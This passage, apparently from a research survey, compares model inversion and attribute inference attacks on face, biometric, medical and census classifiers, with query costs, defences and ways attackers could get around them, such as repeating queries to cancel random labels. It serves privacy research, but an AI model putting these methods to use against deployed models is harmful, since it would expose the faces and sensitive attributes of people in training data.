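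The gap on CelebA grew from 5 points to 33 when the generator's training photographs came from FFHQ. PLG-MI hardly suffered from the change, but LOKT's generator produced faces with the requested name less reliably throughout training. An attacker with the weights can apparently make up for less suitable auxiliary photographs better than an attacker with only labels.

The standard judge may exaggerate the gap. When Ho and colleagues re-scored the attacks on CelebA, BREP-MI was almost level with PLG-MI, although the standard judge had put them 18 points apart. They had only about 300 BREP-MI images, so they could easily have missed a true difference of several points, and they didn't re-score LOKT. Accuracy also varies between laboratories. Using the standard judge, four papers report accuracies from 57% to 81% for BREP-MI against a VGG16 network trained on CelebA.

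Human raters have compared label-only attacks with each other, but not with other kinds of attack. Nguyen and colleagues showed workers on Mechanical Turk five real photographs of a person beside one face produced by LOKT and one by BREP-MI. The workers preferred LOKT's face 64.3% of the time, so its advantage over BREP-MI isn't due only to the classifier used to score the attacks.

Torp and colleagues expect newer, high-resolution attacks with full access to stay ahead of label-only attacks, but they don't test this directly. They report 88.2% for PPA on an undefended FaceScrub model, compared with LOKT's 58.6%, but the two experiments used different image sizes, networks, judges and numbers of people. Nguyen and colleagues also tried larger photographs, 128 pixels on each side, and LOKT reached 70.6% and BREP-MI 50.3%. They did not include a full-access attack in that comparison.

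The newest experiments mostly reuse older methods. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks*, from October 2026, lists four label-only attacks, none later than 2024, and applies one of them, BREP-MI, to iris recognition. An attack counts as successful only if both the target model and an independent judge recognise the intended person. BREP-MI succeeded 63.3% of the time on a model whose numerical precision was reduced to about 4.5 bits. Adding a defence that adjusts the model's output probabilities cut this to 37.3%. Such adjustments affect a label-only attacker only when they change the model's top answer, and the defence also lowered the model's accuracy from 92.8% to 87.6%.

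*Robust Privacy* proposes a defence that hides the effect of small input changes, and it describes BREP-MI as probing small perturbations. But BREP-MI's spheres grew to about six times their original radius while accuracy was still rising, so a defence that hides only small changes might do little against the later rounds.

### Finding a face to start from

BREP-MI can't begin until the model labels some generated face with the name of the person under attack. LOKT's classifier likewise learns nothing about a name the model never returns. These attacks found enough examples with 50, 200 or 1,000 names and millions of queries. Coverage was much worse in Li and colleagues' tests on the ResNet50 with 8,631 names, where query budgets were far smaller. The table shows the share of people whose names the model gave to no generated face. The last column gives the share expected if every name were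 equally likely.

| Faces generated | CelebA generator | FFHQ generator | Equally likely names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 88.1% | 84.5% | 74.9% |
| 5,000 | 82.4% | 75.7% | 56.0% |
| 10,000 | 74.9% | 66.0% | 31.4% |
| 20,000 | 65.9% | 53.8% | 9.9% |

With the CelebA generator, the first 2,500 queries produced faces for about 1,020 people, or one new person for every two or three queries. The last 10,000 queries added about 780 people, or one for every 13 queries. After 40,000 faces, more than half of the people still had none.

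The chance of finding a particular person depends on how often the model gives random faces that person's name. If this happens with probability $p$ for each face, the chance of at least one match in $n$ queries is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

For a name that comes up once in 100,000 faces, 20,000 queries give

$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{20{,}000} \approx 0.18.$$

So the attacker would have about an 18% chance of finding a starting face. They would need about 69,000 queries for a 50% chance and about 300,000 for a 95% chance. At \$0.001 per query, 300,000 queries would cost \$300 before the search begins, which a determined attacker might well pay. For a name that the model predicts for one in ten million faces, a 95% chance would cost \$30,000.

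The attacker doesn't know $p$ in advance and learns little about it from failure. After 20,000 queries without a match, the attacker can be about 95% confident only that the name comes up less than once in 6,700 faces. The true figure might be one in 10,000, or the generator might be unable to produce any face that the model would give that name. An attacker who could see scores would at least have the small scores used to train SMILE's surrogate.

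The large query budgets in the earlier experiments hide this problem. LOKT's first stage alone sends 12.16 million faces to the target model. If a fixed generator produced a face that the target labeled with the right name only once in 100,000 tries, that many queries would still yield about 120 such faces.

To avoid sending millions of queries, Li and colleagues proposed that label-only attacks should instead aim to expose as many people as possible with as few queries as possible. The attacker targets the people whose names appear most often among the predicted labels. Li and colleagues tested this by training SMILE's surrogate on labels and running MIRROR on it, without the final search on the real target. Attack accuracy ranged from 16% to 59% across two target models, two generators and sets of 2,500 to 20,000 generated faces. Each figure appears to be based on 49 people.

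PPA, with full access, reached between 94% and 100% on the same two models without picking easy targets. This suggests more strongly than the low-resolution comparisons do that attacks on large models perform much worse with only labels than with full access, although a final label-only search such as BREP-MI's might have narrowed the gap.

Which people are easy to expose depends heavily on the generator. For each generator, Li and colleagues listed the 300 people who appeared most often as the predicted label for 40,000 generated faces. The CelebA and FFHQ lists shared 63 people, while chance would give about 10. Some people are therefore exposed to attackers using either generator, but most appear on only one list. An owner who tests a model with a single generator can't conclude that people missed in that test are safe.

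Uneven coverage helps an attacker who will accept any victim, because the attacker can learn whom to target from the first few thousand queries. It is a serious obstacle for an attacker who wants the face of one particular person. A real photograph of that person could provide a starting point, but an attacker who had one would already have the face. Without a photograph, the attacker may use the entire query budget before the model predicts that person's label even once.

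## Experiments that take one advantage away from the attacker at a time

Published attacks usually differ in their generators, target networks, query budgets and judges all at once, so comparing two of them reveals little about how much any single advantage helps the attacker. A few experiments change one thing and hold most of the rest fixed. In these, worse auxiliary data made attacks much less effective, while not knowing the architecture mattered much less. The effect of restricting or altering the model's outputs varied widely, and nearly all the evidence on altered outputs comes from attackers who did not try to work around the alteration.

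### Photographs, different photographs and paintings

Ho and colleagues re-scored full-access attacks with Gemini, including seven pairs that differ only in the auxiliary photographs. In every pair, the target model recognised 1,000 people from CelebA. The attacker had CelebA photographs of other people in one attack and photographs from FFHQ in the other.

| Attack and target network | Gemini, CelebA | Gemini, FFHQ | Standard judge, CelebA | Standard judge, FFHQ |
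|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLG-MI, VGG16 | 73.7% | 48.5% | 98.7% | 88.7% |
| LOMMA, IR152 | 79.8% | 44.9% | 90.4% | 77.7% |
| LOMMA, FaceNet64 | 78.7% | 46.3% | 92.0% | 72.1% |
| LOMMA, VGG16 | 79.9% | 55.3% | 90.1% | 63.1% |
| KED-MI, IR152 | 66.7% | 37.7% | 79.3% | 52.2% |
| KED-MI, FaceNet64 | 65.7% | 36.1% | 80.5% | 54.6% |
| KED-MI, VGG16 | 69.5% | 38.1% | 73.1% | 42.5% |

With Gemini as the judge, switching to FFHQ always lowered the attacker's score by between 25 and 35 points. Under the standard judge, the drops range from 10 to 31 points, and the smallest is for PLG-MI. Nguyen and colleagues also found that PLG-MI hardly suffered from this switch under the standard judge, which suggested that an attacker with the weights can make up for less suitable photographs. The Gemini figures weaken that conclusion, because the weights may have helped PLG-MI keep its score under the standard judge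 more than they helped it preserve the likeness.

Faces from artworks were a far worse substitute for the private training data than photographs were. When IF-GMI attacked a FaceScrub model using a generator trained on FFHQ, a set of photographs, Gemini accepted 34.46% of the results as matches. With a generator trained on MetFaces, a collection of faces from works of art, Gemini accepted 1.56%. Gemini wrongly matches 4.41% of real photographs of different people, so the 1.56% is not evidence that any of the results showed the right person. The standard judge's acceptance rate fell only from 95.85% to 72.50%.

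I would not read the 1.56% as proof that nothing leaked.

A random guess among 530 names would be right 0.2% of the time, so the attack must have extracted some information about its targets from the model. Gemini's judgments may also have been too strict. Its prompt made no allowance for brushwork, so a painting that fairly resembles the target could fail a comparison with four photographs. Human ratings would help to show whether the faces lost their likeness or only look different because they are painted.

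### Distribution shift when the attacker sees only scores

RLB-MI, the reinforcement-learning attack, lost nearly half its accuracy when FFHQ replaced CelebA. *Breaking the Black-Box* (Liu, Jiang and Lin, 2024) presents CG-MI, a score-access attack designed for this situation. It uses a ready-made StyleGAN2 and assumes the attacker knows only what kind of task the target performs.

The main design choice is which of the generator's two latent vectors to search. Full-access attacks such as PPA adjust the second, which has 14 × 512 = 7,168 entries in this generator. When Liu and colleagues tried that without gradients, the search drifted away from natural faces and found images that the target model scored highly but a separate judge did not. CG-MI instead searches the first vector, which has only 512 entries. The generator's first stage converts any values the search tries into a normal second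 vector. The search algorithm, CMA-ES, draws a batch of candidates, keeps the best, and learns which combinations of changes tend to raise the score. Finally, the attacker resizes and flips the best candidates and keeps the one that scores best across these altered versions.

Under distribution shift, the paper reports gains of more than 49% on CelebA and 58% on FaceScrub over the previous best score-access attack, using the standard kind of judge. That earlier attack relied on an older, low-resolution generator, so the gains combine a better generator with a better search. They show that an attacker who sees scores can cope with some shift, but not how much accuracy the attack still loses to it. No success rate exists for a shift as large as paintings. Li and colleagues ran SMILE with painted faces but published only sample images.

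Closely matched data help less with SMILE's first step, in which the attacker sends images to the target and trains a surrogate on the outputs. Li and colleagues tested an extreme case by sending the private photographs themselves. The table shows how often the surrogate then classified real photographs correctly, for a ResNet50 target and an InceptionV1 surrogate.

| Images sent | Generated faces, CelebA | Generated faces, FFHQ | The private photographs |
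|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 8.9% | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| 5,000 | 9.2% | 23.8% | 18.9% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% | 32.3% | 33.2% |

With 2,500 queries, perfectly matched images were the worst choice. Li and colleagues explain that the target assigns very high confidence to one name when given its own training photographs, so each answer contains little other information. An unfamiliar face gets a flatter list of scores, which provides the surrogate with information about many people at once. The attacker therefore needs good auxiliary data mainly for the generator.

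### Palmprints, irises and dogs

There is little evidence from experiments on images other than faces. Ho and colleagues re-scored one attack on a dog-breed classifier. The attack used a generator trained on a different collection of dog photographs from the classifier's. Gemini accepted 74.58% of the results, but there was no matched generator for comparison, and a breed is easier to capture than a person's identity.

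*On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* includes attacks on ordinary, full-precision models for three kinds of biometric image. An attack succeeds only if both the target model and an independent judge identify the right person.

| Target model | People | Auxiliary images | BREP-MI (labels) | RLB-MI (scores) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ResNet-50 | 530 | 195,721, different collection | 52.1% | 57.9% |
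| Palmprints, ResNet-50 | 50 | 4,682, same collection | 20.0% | 54.0% |
| Irises, ResNet-50 | 150 | 17,000, same collection | 66.0% | 90.7% |
| Irises, Swin | 150 | 17,000, same collection | 6.7% | 20.0% |

The label-only attack did much worse on palmprints than on faces, even though its auxiliary palmprints came from the same collection as the private ones, so matching data evidently don't guarantee success. The reason is unclear, because the number of people, the number of auxiliary images and the quality of the generators also differ between the two tests. The two iris rows use the same people and the same auxiliary images, but their success rates differ by a factor of four or more. The Swin network was also far less accurate than the other, at 68.9% against 95.2%, so it may have learned less that an attacker could use.

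### When the architecture is unknown

Many attacks never use the target's architecture. BREP-MI and RLB-MI, for example, need only the target's outputs. An attacker who trains a surrogate, however, must choose an architecture for it. To test how much that choice matters, Li and colleagues ran SMILE with six different surrogates on four of their targets.

| Target model and its training data | Generator | Worst surrogate | Best surrogate | RLB-MI |
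|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, VGGFace | CelebA | 70.1% | 72.1% | 71.4% |
| VGG16 with batch normalisation, VGGFace | FFHQ | 56.5% | 75.4% | 61.2% |
| InceptionV1, CASIA | FFHQ | 49.4% | 64.6% | 53.1% |
| SphereFace, CASIA | FFHQ | 38.4% | 58.5% | 16.3% |

The choice changed the result very little in the first row and by up to 20 points in the last. Each run covered only 49 people, and the reported margins reach about six points, so some of the spread is noise. A poor choice can still make SMILE do worse than RLB-MI, as in the second and third rows.

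Choosing a surrogate with the target's architecture did not reliably give the best result. In four of Li and colleagues' tests, the surrogate and the target were both InceptionV1 networks, and that surrogate came first in only one. On the CASIA model with the FFHQ generator, it came fifth out of six. The attacker can avoid much of the guesswork by training all six surrogates on the same 2,500 stored answers, which takes computing time but no extra queries. Sending each surrogate's best face to the target once would then show which one scores highest.

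*Turning Black Box into White Box* studies an attacker who works out the architecture from a distilled dataset. Distillation compresses a large training set into a small synthetic one, so that models trained on it perform about as well as models trained on the original. An owner might publish the synthetic set, believing that it protects the real data.

The attacker trains a network on the published set and records its loss after each round of training. The shape of the resulting loss curve depends on how the owner made the set. The attacker makes synthetic sets using five distillation methods and four architectures, collects 500 curves for each of the 20 combinations, and trains a classifier to identify the combination from the curve. The classifier was right more than 75% of the time in most tests, compared with 5% for guessing. However, every test used one of those 20 combinations, and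 the classifier cannot identify an architecture missing from its training data.

The attacker then trains a local copy on the synthetic set and inverts that copy with full access, without querying the owner's model. In the inversion experiments, the local copy was always a ResNet18, whatever architecture the owner had used. With the most effective distillation method and 1,000 synthetic images per class, the standard judge accepted 94% or 95% of the results for all four of the owner's architectures. Knowing the architecture therefore made a difference of about one percentage point at most, far less than the synthetic data did.

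Even these percentages overstate the leak. The private images came from CIFAR-10, which has ten everyday classes such as cats and aeroplanes, and the attacker's auxiliary data included other images from that collection. When the attacker's generator learned from the auxiliary images alone, without the two losses that use the local copy, the judge still accepted 47%. Using the copy in the same test raised the figure to 94%, so the auxiliary data accounted for half of the 94%.

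### Rounded scores, short lists and bare labels

A service can return less information without changing its model. It can round the scores, hide all but the top few, or return only a name, but each of these options still reveals the top name. BREP-MI and LOKT need nothing else, so these restrictions can't reduce an attacker's success below what a label-only attack achieves. They don't reduce recognition accuracy, although users lose the confidence scores.

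Coarse rounding stopped Fredrikson and colleagues' own attack, but that attack still relied on tiny changes in the score. An attacker who knew about the rounding could switch to a label-only method. Yang and colleagues' inversion network is one of the few attacks designed for shortened score lists. They trained it on lists shortened in the same way, and ten scores were enough for it. Li and colleagues report results for SMILE with complete lists and, without its final search, with labels alone, but none with shortened lists.

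The biometric experiments above give a direct estimate of how much the scores help the attacker. Without them, the attacker did 6 points worse on faces, 34 on palmprints, 25 on the ResNet-50 iris model and 13 on the Swin iris model. BREP-MI, the attack without scores, did worse even though it had 100,000 search queries per person, while RLB-MI had at most 10,000 rounds.

### Answers with noise in them

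Other defences alter the model's answers instead of shortening them. The table gives measured results for random wrong labels, *Robust Privacy*, the Stealthy Shield Defense from 2025, and quantisation, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision. None of the attacks in the table were adjusted for the defence.

| Defence | Target | Attack | Attack success | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
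| Random wrong labels | Faces, 1,000 people | BREP-MI | 73% → 71% | 100% → 95.4% |
| *Robust Privacy*, noise 0.03 | Same | BREP-MI | 73% → 44% | 100% → 100% |
| *Robust Privacy*, noise 0.05 | Same | BREP-MI | 73% → 21% | 100% → 98.4% |
| *Robust Privacy*, noise 0.08 | Same | BREP-MI | 73% → 8% | 100% → 81.6% |
| Stealthy Shield | Irises, 150 people | BREP-MI | 66.0% → 65.3% | 95.2% → 94.0% |
| Stealthy Shield | Same | RLB-MI | 90.7% → 82.7% | 95.2% → 94.0% |
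| 4-bit model, calibrated only | Same | RLB-MI | 90.7% → 34.0% | 95.2% → 21.3% |
| 4-bit model, refined | Same | RLB-MI | 90.7% → 86.7% | 95.2% → 92.7% |
| 4-bit model, refined | Palmprints, 50 people | RLB-MI | 54% → 26% | 99.0% → 96.6% |
| 4-bit model, refined, with Stealthy Shield | Irises, 150 people | BREP-MI | 66.0% → 33.3% | 95.2% → 86.3% |

Random wrong labels are the simplest of these. With a fixed probability, the service replaces the model's answer with another name chosen at random. In the first row, the service kept the model's answer 95% of the time. This barely affected BREP-MI, probably because it averages over 32 directions in every round. Replacing more answers would hurt users more than an informed attacker. If the service draws fresh randomness for every query, an attacker can send the same query three times and take the majority answer, which restores the model's answer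 at least 99% of the time.

*Robust Privacy* uses noise to make the answers more stable. For each query, the service makes up to 100 copies of the image, adds random noise of size $\sigma$ to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common name. The method comes with a guarantee that the answer stays the same for every image within a distance $R$ of the one sent:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

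Here $p_A$ is a cautious estimate of how often noisy copies get the winning name, $p_B$ is the same kind of estimate for the runner-up, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. An attacker learns nothing from changes smaller than $R$.

The guaranteed distance is tiny in the face experiment. If $\sigma$ is 0.05 and all 100 copies agree, then $p_A$ is at least 0.955 with 99% confidence, which gives an $R$ of about 0.085. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of that size spread evenly over a 64-by-64 colour image alters each value by a fifth of one brightness level out of 256. BREP-MI's probes produce visibly different faces, so the guarantee can't explain why its success fell from 73% to 21%. Perhaps generated faces are less stable under noise than real photographs, so the search no longer gets the target's name in places where it used to.

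The noise may also reduce accuracy more on new photographs than the table shows. The undefended model named all 1,000 test photographs correctly, which could mean that it had trained on them. Every answer also takes 100 runs of the model. *Robust Privacy* still did much better than training with differential privacy on the same task, which reduced attack success to 17% only when accuracy fell to 61.7%. The privacy budgets in that comparison exceeded three million, which is too large for the formal guarantee to be meaningful.

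### Stealthy Shield and low-precision models

The Stealthy Shield Defense adjusts the list of probabilities after the model has computed it. According to *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks*, the total change may not exceed $\varepsilon$ times the entropy of the list, so uncertain answers can change more than confident ones. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and two names have probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48, the entropy is 0.69 (using natural logarithms) and the total change can be at most 0.069. The defence can therefore reverse the order of the two names, which takes just over 0.04. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it cannot, because the limit is 0.033 and reversing the order would take 0.8.

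The defence can thus change the top name only where the model is nearly undecided. Label-only attacks get their information from these cases, but a confident model is seldom undecided. At this setting, the defence would change about 0.3% of the full-precision iris model's answers, and BREP-MI recovered only one fewer person out of 150. The defence worked much better on low-precision models trained to be less confident, where it changed about 5% of answers and halved BREP-MI's success. The changed answers also account for the lost accuracy. Results against RLB-MI were erratic. On one 4-bit model, adding the defence raised the attack's success from 81.3% to 88.0%.

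Quantisation needs no extra step when the model answers a query, and many owners use it anyway to save memory. In a 4-bit model, each stored number can take only 16 values. Plain 4-bit rounding cut RLB-MI's success on irises to 34%, but it also left the model hardly able to recognise anyone. On faces, it lowered both attack success and accuracy by about four points.

Lower precision did not steadily improve protection either. On palmprints, the 8-bit and 6-bit models were both 98.0% accurate, and RLB-MI succeeded 40% of the time against the 8-bit model and 28% against the 6-bit model. At 4 bits, accuracy fell to 60.1% and attack success rose to 32%. With 50 people, that rise is only two more successes, which could easily be chance.

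The paper's own method adjusts how each number is rounded, to recover accuracy without moving the classes further apart inside the model. It gave the best result in the palmprint experiments, halving RLB-MI's success while lowering accuracy by 2.5 points. On irises, it restored accuracy but also most of the risk. On faces, one 3.5-bit version lost about seven points of accuracy, while RLB-MI's success rose from 57.9% to 60.4%. The accuracy figures are also slightly inflated, because the test images were used to help decide when to stop the adjustment.

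### Defences built into training

Li and colleagues tested four defences that change how the owner trains the model. BiDO discourages the network's internal values from depending on details of the input that don't help to predict the name. MID limits how much the output reveals about the input, and adds random noise when the model makes a prediction. Negative label smoothing trains the model to make more confident predictions. The fourth defence trains only the later layers on private data. All the target models were trained to recognise the 8,631 people in VGGFace2, and the generator was trained on CelebA.

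| Target and defence | Accuracy lost, points | PPA (full access) | MIRROR (scores) | RLB-MI | SMILE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, BiDO | 2.3 | 93.9% | 12.2% | 8.2% | 22.5% |
| MobileNetV2, MID | 3.2 | 93.9% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 14.3% |
| MobileNetV2, label smoothing | 2.1 | 87.8% | 8.2% | 4.1% | 30.6% |
| MobileNetV2, later layers only | 0.7 | 81.6% | 6.1% | 14.3% | 20.4% |
| Swin, BiDO | 1.6 | 55.1% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 22.5% |
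| Swin, MID | 3.7 | 83.7% | 4.1% | 18.4% | 6.1% |
| Swin, label smoothing | 0.7 | 65.3% | 10.2% | 8.2% | 24.5% |
| Swin, later layers only | 1.2 | 34.7% | 2.0% | 4.1% | 10.2% |

Li and colleagues conclude that these defences affect score-access attacks much more than full-access ones. The MobileNetV2 results are consistent with this, with PPA still succeeding at least 82% of the time and no score-access attack passing 31%. But the paper gives no results for undefended versions of these two networks, so the size of each drop is unknown. The nearest comparison is with the undefended ResNet50 and InceptionV1 models of the same people, on which PPA reached 94% to 100% and SMILE 39% to 50%. This comparison suggests that the defences on MobileNetV2 reduced SMILE's success rate a good deal more than PPA's, which fell little.

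The Swin rows are harder to interpret. PPA also lost heavily there, and it lost more points than SMILE did. Some of this may come from the network rather than the defences, because the undefended Swin iris model was much harder to attack than the ResNet-50 one.

The evidence for Li and colleagues' conclusion is stronger with the FFHQ generator. SMILE reached 69% to 90% on the undefended models but only 6% to 31% on the defended ones, while PPA still reached 82% to 100% on MobileNetV2. A difference between networks would have to be very large to explain the gap between the two attacks.

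One possible reason is that an attacker with the weights can still compute which way to move when the scores barely change, but an attacker who sees only scores needs visible differences. Sharper predictions would also shrink the small scores that SMILE's surrogate uses to learn about people who are never the top prediction. The standard judge may also be unreliable here. When Ho and colleagues used Gemini to re-score PPA against a model with only its later layers trained on private data, most of the apparent protection disappeared. Nobody has re-scored the score-access attacks this way.

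### Attackers who know about the defence

Some of this protection may appear only because the attacks were run with unsuitable settings. Smith and colleagues retuned PPA in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (October 2026), and the gap in attack accuracy between an undefended face model and a defended one shrank by more than half.

That attacker had full access, and the score-access results above include no comparable retuning, though they do contain a hint that it would help. MID's noise disrupted SMILE's final search so badly that Li and colleagues left that step out and relied on the surrogate alone. RLB-MI could still search by querying the noisy model, and it beat SMILE by 12 to 20 points in three of the four tests against MID.

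A more obvious way to get around *Robust Privacy* is to train a copy of the protected model from its labels. The paper tests this on a ten-class image model and concludes that the method isn't designed to prevent it. The copy got worse largely because the protected model did. LOKT already attacks such a copy with full access, where the noisy voting no longer interferes. Running LOKT against *Robust Privacy* would be a much harder test than running BREP-MI with its recommended settings.

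BREP-MI and LOKT were designed to attack models that return only labels, so their results are a better guide to lasting protection than the figures for noisy or adjusted answers. Averaging repeated answers can remove noise that is drawn anew for each query, but it can't recover scores that the service never returns.

An attacker without the weights can prepare for a known defence without querying the target. They could train a model on public faces with the same defence, try different settings on it, and check the results against photographs they already hold. They would first have to find out which defence the service uses. Sending the same photograph several times may expose fresh noise, including the noise that MID adds, but a model trained with any of the other three defences that Li and colleagues tested gives the same answer every time, as an undefended model does.

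## Inferring a missing attribute, compared with guessing without the model

In attribute inference, the attacker guesses a missing field in a record. The field has one correct value, so researchers who hold the full record can check the guess, whereas people and classifiers can disagree about whether a reconstructed face shows the right person. It is harder to tell whether the attacker needed the model to make the guess. The missing field is often related to the ones the attacker already knows, such as age, job and income, so general knowledge may be enough to guess it.

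### The warfarin study

Warfarin prevents blood clots, but the right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Too little leaves a patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Researchers have built models that predict the dose from a patient's background and genes, and they often publish the model but keep the patient records private. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, tested whether an attacker could use such a model to infer a patient's genes.

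Their records came from 21 sites in nine countries. Each record listed the patient's background, other medications, stable dose, and variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. The researchers fitted a linear model to 2,644 patients and set 853 others aside. The attacker had the model, its typical error, the overall frequency of each value in the data, and the target patient's dose and background.

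Each patient has one of three VKORC1 combinations. Always guessing the most common one is right for 36% of patients, while the attack was right for up to 58%. For CYP2C9, about 75% of patients have the most common combination, and the attack was no more accurate than always guessing that one.

The attack follows the basic method of trying each possible value in the missing field and running the model on each completed record. If other fields are missing too, the attacker tries every combination. The attacker then chooses the value $t$ with the largest total:

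$$\text{score}(t) = \sum_{x \,:\, x_t = t} \pi\big(y, f(x)\big) \prod_i p_i(x_i).$$

Here $x$ is a completed record with $t$ in the missing field, $f(x)$ is the predicted dose and $y$ is the real dose. The weight $\pi$ measures how probable the real dose is given that prediction, and $p_i(x_i)$ is the overall frequency of the value in field $i$. This is Bayes' rule with the assumption that the fields are independent.

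Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model predicts 50, 35 and 20 milligrams a week for the combinations G/G, A/G and A/A, and that its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The patient's actual dose is 25 milligrams a week. The three errors are therefore 25, 10 and 5, which give relative weights of 0.04, 0.61 and 0.88. If the combinations are equally common, the attacker chooses A/A, which has a 58% probability of being correct. If A/G is twice as common as each of the others, the attacker chooses A/G, which has a 57% probability.

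### A fact about patients, or a leak about these patients

*Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* (2019) explains that the attack works only if the missing field correlates with the model's output. The gene VKORC1 correlates with the right dose in patients generally, and accounts for about 27% of the variation in stable doses according to the review *Pharmacogenetic studies with oral anticoagulants*. Anyone who knows this can use a patient's dose to infer their variant of the gene, so one can object that the attack merely applies medical knowledge and reveals nothing about the 2,644 patients in particular.

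The study's results mostly support this objection. When Fredrikson and colleagues ran the attack on the 853 patients they had set aside, accuracy on VKORC1 was only three points lower than on the training patients. About 19 of the 22 points gained over guessing therefore apply equally to patients outside the training data. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) gives the same correction, from 22% to 3%. The remaining three points are a small leak about the training patients, but a gap of this kind persisted on average when the researchers repeated the test with 100 different splits of the data.

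They also trained a model to predict VKORC1 directly from the rest of the record. It was about five percentage points more accurate than the attack, so someone with comparable patient records would have gained little from using the dosing model.

With differential privacy at $\varepsilon = 1$, the attack beat guessing by only about five points. But in simulated clinical trials, private dosing models with $\varepsilon$ of 5 or less raised the risk of death and other serious harm by up to 26% compared with the usual fixed starting dose.

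### How much to credit to the model

Imputation means filling in a missing value from general statistics, without using the target model. Imputing the attribute from the same outside data the attacker has shows how well the attacker could have guessed it without the model.

Suppose an attacker guesses a yes-or-no field for 1,000 people in the training set. Always guessing "no" gets 600 right, an imputer gets 780 right, and an attack that also uses the model gets 800 right. The attack beats always guessing "no" by 20 percentage points, but the model accounts for only two of those points, or 20 people.

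Those two points can have two origins. Suppose the imputer is just as accurate on people outside the training set, and the attack is right for 79.5% of them. Then

$$80 - 78 = (80 - 79.5) + (79.5 - 78).$$

The first bracket, half a point, is information the model leaked about people whose records were in the training set. The second, 1.5 points, is information about the population that the attacker got from the model and didn't have in their own data.

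The two-point difference could also be due to chance. If the attack corrects 200 of the imputer's wrong answers but gets 180 of its right answers wrong, the net gain of 20 is only about one standard error. If the attack corrects 25 and gets 5 wrong, the same gain is more than three standard errors, and the attack has exposed 25 people whom imputation would have missed.

### Attacks with scores and with labels only

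*Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues, 2022) presents two attacks that don't need the overall frequencies. For a yes-or-no field, the score-access attack queries the model once with each value. If only one value makes the model predict the person's known outcome, the attacker chooses that value. If both do, the attacker chooses the one with the higher confidence score. If neither does, the attacker chooses the one for which the model is less confident in its wrong answer.

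In the label-only attack, the attacker first collects the records for which only one value of the missing field makes the model predict the known outcome. The attacker assumes that this value is correct, trains a second model on these records to predict the missing field from the others, and then applies the second model to everyone. Both attacks take two queries per person.

In the main experiment, the target model predicted whether someone earned more than \$50,000 a year, and the missing field was whether they were married. Against a decision tree trained on 35,222 census records, the attack using scores was right for 70.3% of people and the attack using labels for 70.1%. The older method, which weighs frequencies, was right for 61.3%, and always guessing "single" was right for 52.0%. Mehnaz and colleagues found their attacks equally effective on people outside the training data. They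 compared the attacks with random guessing and with always choosing the most common value, but not with an imputer.

The published counts allow a stricter comparison. The attacker knows each person's income bracket, and the rule "married if they earn more than \$50,000" is right for 70.1% of the training set. Against a neural network trained on the same records, the label-only attack amounted to this rule. It marked 8,773 people as married, the same number as earned more than \$50,000, and income was the only field that the second model used. The attack sent 70,444 queries to produce a rule that an attacker could have guessed without any.

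The rule also explains why the attack on this network was right for 85.9% of women but only 62.4% of men. The gap reflects how well income predicts marriage for each sex in these data, although Mehnaz and colleagues present it as a sign that some groups are more vulnerable than others.

In a social survey, 19.8% of people said they had watched an X-rated film in the past year. The score-access attack on a decision tree inferred this missing answer correctly for 61% of people, well below the 80% accuracy of always guessing "no". However, always guessing "no" never identifies anyone who said yes. When the attack guessed "yes", it was right 25% of the time, modestly better than the 19.8% expected from picking people at random.

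The strongest sign of a leak about training records comes from the smallest dataset, a survey of 331 people about how they like their steak. For 75 of them, only one of four age groups made a decision tree return the right steak preference, and for 72 of the 75 that age group was correct. The tree reproduced 96% of the answers it was trained on, while a neural network trained on the same survey reproduced 34%. The tree had probably memorised individual respondents, but the survey was too small to set some aside and test this directly.

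### Imputation with the same data

*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) made the missing comparison. Jayaraman and Evans built two datasets, one of 925,128 Texas hospital patients and one of 1,676,013 people from the 2019 US census. They trained a neural network on 50,000 records from each, to predict a patient's surgical procedure in the first and whether a person earned more than \$90,000 in the second.

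The attacker tried to identify Hispanic patients, who made up about 28% of the hospital records, and Asian people, who made up about 6% of the census records. In each case, the attacker ranked 10,000 people from the training set and named the 100 most likely to belong to the group. This tests whether an attacker can confidently pick out members of a minority, which average accuracy may not reveal.

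The imputer was a neural network trained on 50, 500 or 5,000 complete records of other people. The score-access attack filled in the sensitive value and read the model's confidence in the person's known outcome. The new full-access attack used the attacker's records to find the ten neurons whose activity correlated most strongly with the sensitive value, then ranked people by those neurons' activity. The combined attacks below used a decision tree to merge each attack's result with the imputer's. Each figure is the number of the 100 named people who had the sensitive value.

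| Dataset and attacker's records | Imputation | Scores and imputation | Full access alone | Full access and imputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, 5,000 | 62 | 60 | 49 | 64 |
| Hospital, 500 | 39 | 42 | 52 | 51 |
| Hospital, 50 | 24 | 33 | 47 | 50 |
| Census, 5,000 | 91 | 89 | 85 | 87 |
| Census, 500 | 25 | 27 | 82 | 85 |
| Census, 50 | 55 | 60 | 67 | 73 |

With 5,000 records, no attack beat imputation by more than the variation between runs. Picking records by the attacks' scores alone found 28 Hispanic patients in 100 picks and 5 Asian people in 100, about the same as picking at random. Adding the scores to imputation seldom improved the results by more than the margin of error.

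The exceptions occurred when the attacker had few records, especially unrepresentative ones. With 50 census records from the least populated areas, imputation found 42 of 100, and the decision tree that also used scores found 63. A simpler combination, multiplying the imputer's estimate by the score, found only 34. The scores may have helped here, but the result depends heavily on how the attacker used them.

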